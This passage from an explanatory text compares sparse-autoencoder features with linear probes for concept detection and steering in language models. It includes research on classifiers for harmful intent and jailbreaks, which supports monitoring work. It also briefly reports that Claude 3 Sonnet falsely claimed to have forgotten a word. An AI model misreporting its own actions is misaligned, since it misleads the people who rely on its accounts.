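When more labeled examples are available, the standard alternative is a linear probe, the kind of classifier Chanin and colleagues used to detect first letters. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and training adjusts the weights so that examples with the concept score higher than examples without it. A simpler version, difference in means, skips this training and uses the average activation with the concept minus the average without it as the weights.

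Like a linear probe, a feature's encoder row computes a weighted sum of the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats a sparse autoencoder as a collection of linear probes with unknown labels. A probe is trained to detect one concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations using few features at a time. A probe should therefore do better on the kind of text it was trained on. Researchers hoped that features would do better on new kinds of text, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

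### Why a specific feature can be a poor detector

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 messages ask a medical question. A feature labeled "medical questions" fires on 310 messages, of which 300 really are medical. Then

precision = 300 / 310 ≈ 97%

recall = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

Precision and recall are what earlier sections called specificity and sensitivity. The feature has almost perfect precision but misses 700 of the 1,000 medical questions. It might fire only when a message names a drug, or narrower features might have absorbed the other cases. A probe that flags 1,050 messages, 900 of them medical, has a lower precision of 86% but a recall of 90%, which makes it far more useful for finding medical questions.

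Many studies report a single number, the AUC. This is the chance that a classifier gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a detector that is simply on or off, the AUC is

½ + (recall − false alarm rate) / 2

The feature has a false alarm rate of 10 in 9,000, so its AUC is about 0.65, compared with about 0.94 for the probe. Adding features for symptoms or injuries could recover some of the cases it misses, so researchers usually build classifiers from several features.

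### Classifiers on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. For each task, they ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including a linear probe.

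The researchers tested whether features would help someone who already had the other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with feature classifiers among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

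Features brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to be more useful: training sets of as few as two examples, one class as rare as 5%, and up to half of the labels flipped. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, the feature classifier often did worse than a linear probe.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on the same text translated into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. Some features do work in many languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

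In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for features in detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which features outperformed the other methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the other methods still used only the last token. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the comparison, the share fell to 8.7%.

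Features helped the researchers find faults in two datasets. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard test of grammar. Three language models voted on 1,000 of CoLA's sentences and rejected 25% of the labels. On the sentences with rejected labels, the feature was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. In the other dataset, a feature for punctuation revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. However, the researchers could also find both faults with an ordinary linear probe, by looking at the texts where it disagreed with the labels or the tokens on which it was most active.

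These results don't measure monosemanticity directly. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over a linear probe, which can already use everything in the activation.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on about 4,000 prompts to a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get past the model's refusals). The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. It also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

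A linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUC of about 0.999. Classifiers that used a single feature did not fit even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

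Some of the missing information was absent from the dictionary's reconstruction. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on new prompts but hardly changed on familiar kinds of prompt. A dictionary can therefore seem to preserve a concept if it is tested only on familiar kinds of prompt.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it. Or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, or represent them impurely. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last two would be faults in the dictionary.

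The comparison was also slightly unfair to features. Early on, one of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to be a question-mark feature, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final test, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

After this project, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of its own result. Other groups had also found that features did worse than simple methods at classification, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and clear successes against good baselines were few and mostly in narrow settings. The team thought the field was "somewhat over invested" in the method, but still recommended it for exploring unexplained behavior and debugging datasets.

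### Steering toward 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models toward them. Its 500 concepts came from descriptions that a language model wrote for features in Gemma 2 dictionaries, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

In the detection test, these features had an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference in means. Using labeled examples to choose the best feature for each concept raised the average to 0.917, so the dictionary usually did contain a good detector. About 90% of the gap came from pairing concepts with the wrong features, probably because many of the published descriptions were inaccurate.

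For steering, each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. This penalizes both weak steering, which leaves out the concept, and excessive steering, which ruins the text. Averaged over two layers in each of two models, features scored 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

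Prompting is the right comparison when the only goal is to make the concept appear. It is less informative about whether a feature's direction is correct, because developers train chat models to follow written instructions, not to respond to changed activations. Difference in means is a closer comparison, and it outperformed features by much less in steering than in detection. Choosing features with labeled examples worked very well for detection but did not noticeably improve steering.

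### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain that last result by distinguishing features that respond to the input from features that shape the output. In an early layer of Gemma 2, one feature fires on the word "primary". Turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. A feature in a later layer promotes the word "hair". Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, although the text that most activates the feature has no such connection to hair.

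To find features of the second kind, the researchers turned each one up while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the tokens the feature was supposed to promote became likely. They called the result the output score. Few features had both a high output score and a close match between the tokens they fire on and the tokens they promote.

The table compares steering scores for the larger Gemma model. LoRA adapts the model by training a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, learns a direction from examples of the concept.

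| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features, as Wu and colleagues tested them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same features, retested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the test without selecting features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge may explain this. The last row also excludes every concept whose feature failed the cutoff, while the other methods had to steer toward all 500. In a random sample of features from all layers, even a cutoff ten times lower removed about 60%. Steering toward an excluded concept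 would require another feature or method.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead improved the labels. They matched features to topic tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and required a good combination of precision and recall. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in the earlier test, though still less well than prompting. Also filtering by output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that a feature that detects a concept well can often steer toward it too. But the study changed the concepts, labels and strengths together, and prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone. The method also needed labeled data, and one of the main attractions of features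 is that they can be learned without it.

Two later studies point to limits on using single features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features with almost no effect on the output, but some of the remaining features still did not respond at any tested strength. Their share ranged from 2.7% in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% in a deeper one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the best statistical scores are often not the best for steering. Features whose directions resemble a probe's can work about as well, so adding them may help when a dictionary has split a concept into several parts.

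### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of these tests evaluate dictionaries on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named, and there are many good methods for that. A dictionary is more useful for finding concepts that researchers have not yet identified.

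Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on headlines. A probe can predict clicks, but the researcher can't read the reasons off its weights. In work that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them, using the descriptions as hypotheses. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chat models found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

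Poor recall does less damage when a feature is used to generate hypotheses. The medical feature described earlier misses 70% of cases, but it could still lead a researcher to suspect that medical questions matter. The researcher can then test that hypothesis without the feature by labeling the messages directly, so a misleading feature may waste some time but need not distort the conclusion.

Features can also reveal unexpected concepts inside a model. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it cannot do so. They noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before its answer. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. They would not have thought to train a probe for inner conflict in advance. Later Anthropic work, also discussed by Peng and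 colleagues, examined how a model writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended in "it". Before the model began the second line, which would end in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. Further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

This distinction explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues also found their dataset faults with ordinary probes, so dictionaries are not the only way to discover something unexpected. Researchers also can't use a dictionary to find a concept for which it has no feature, and a second dictionary trained from a different random seed may have features for other concepts. Dictionaries are therefore better for generating hypotheses than for showing that nothing has been overlooked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts,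 such as steering, more important, and that features may yet become competitive on those tasks.

Using features successfully for discovery also doesn't show that a model computes with them. The headline study only needed features that describe differences between texts, whereas the researchers in the rhyming experiment intervened on the model.

### How laboratories use dictionaries in 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its methods to suit the problem. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes basing work on measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. The team still uses dictionaries. Smith and Nanda worked on *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a data-analysis toolkit whose uses include finding how the outputs of different models differ. For monitoring known risks,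 Smith and colleagues favor linear probes, which take little compute and did better in their test.

In its June 2026 research updates, Anthropic calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages activations over whole conversation turns instead of working with single tokens. Its researchers also use cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer, as in the experiment with the two features for "green".

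Steering with features remains mainly a research technique. Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less suitable for a product. They value it as a way to check labels. If turning up a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label probably reflects more than a coincidence in the text used to assign it.
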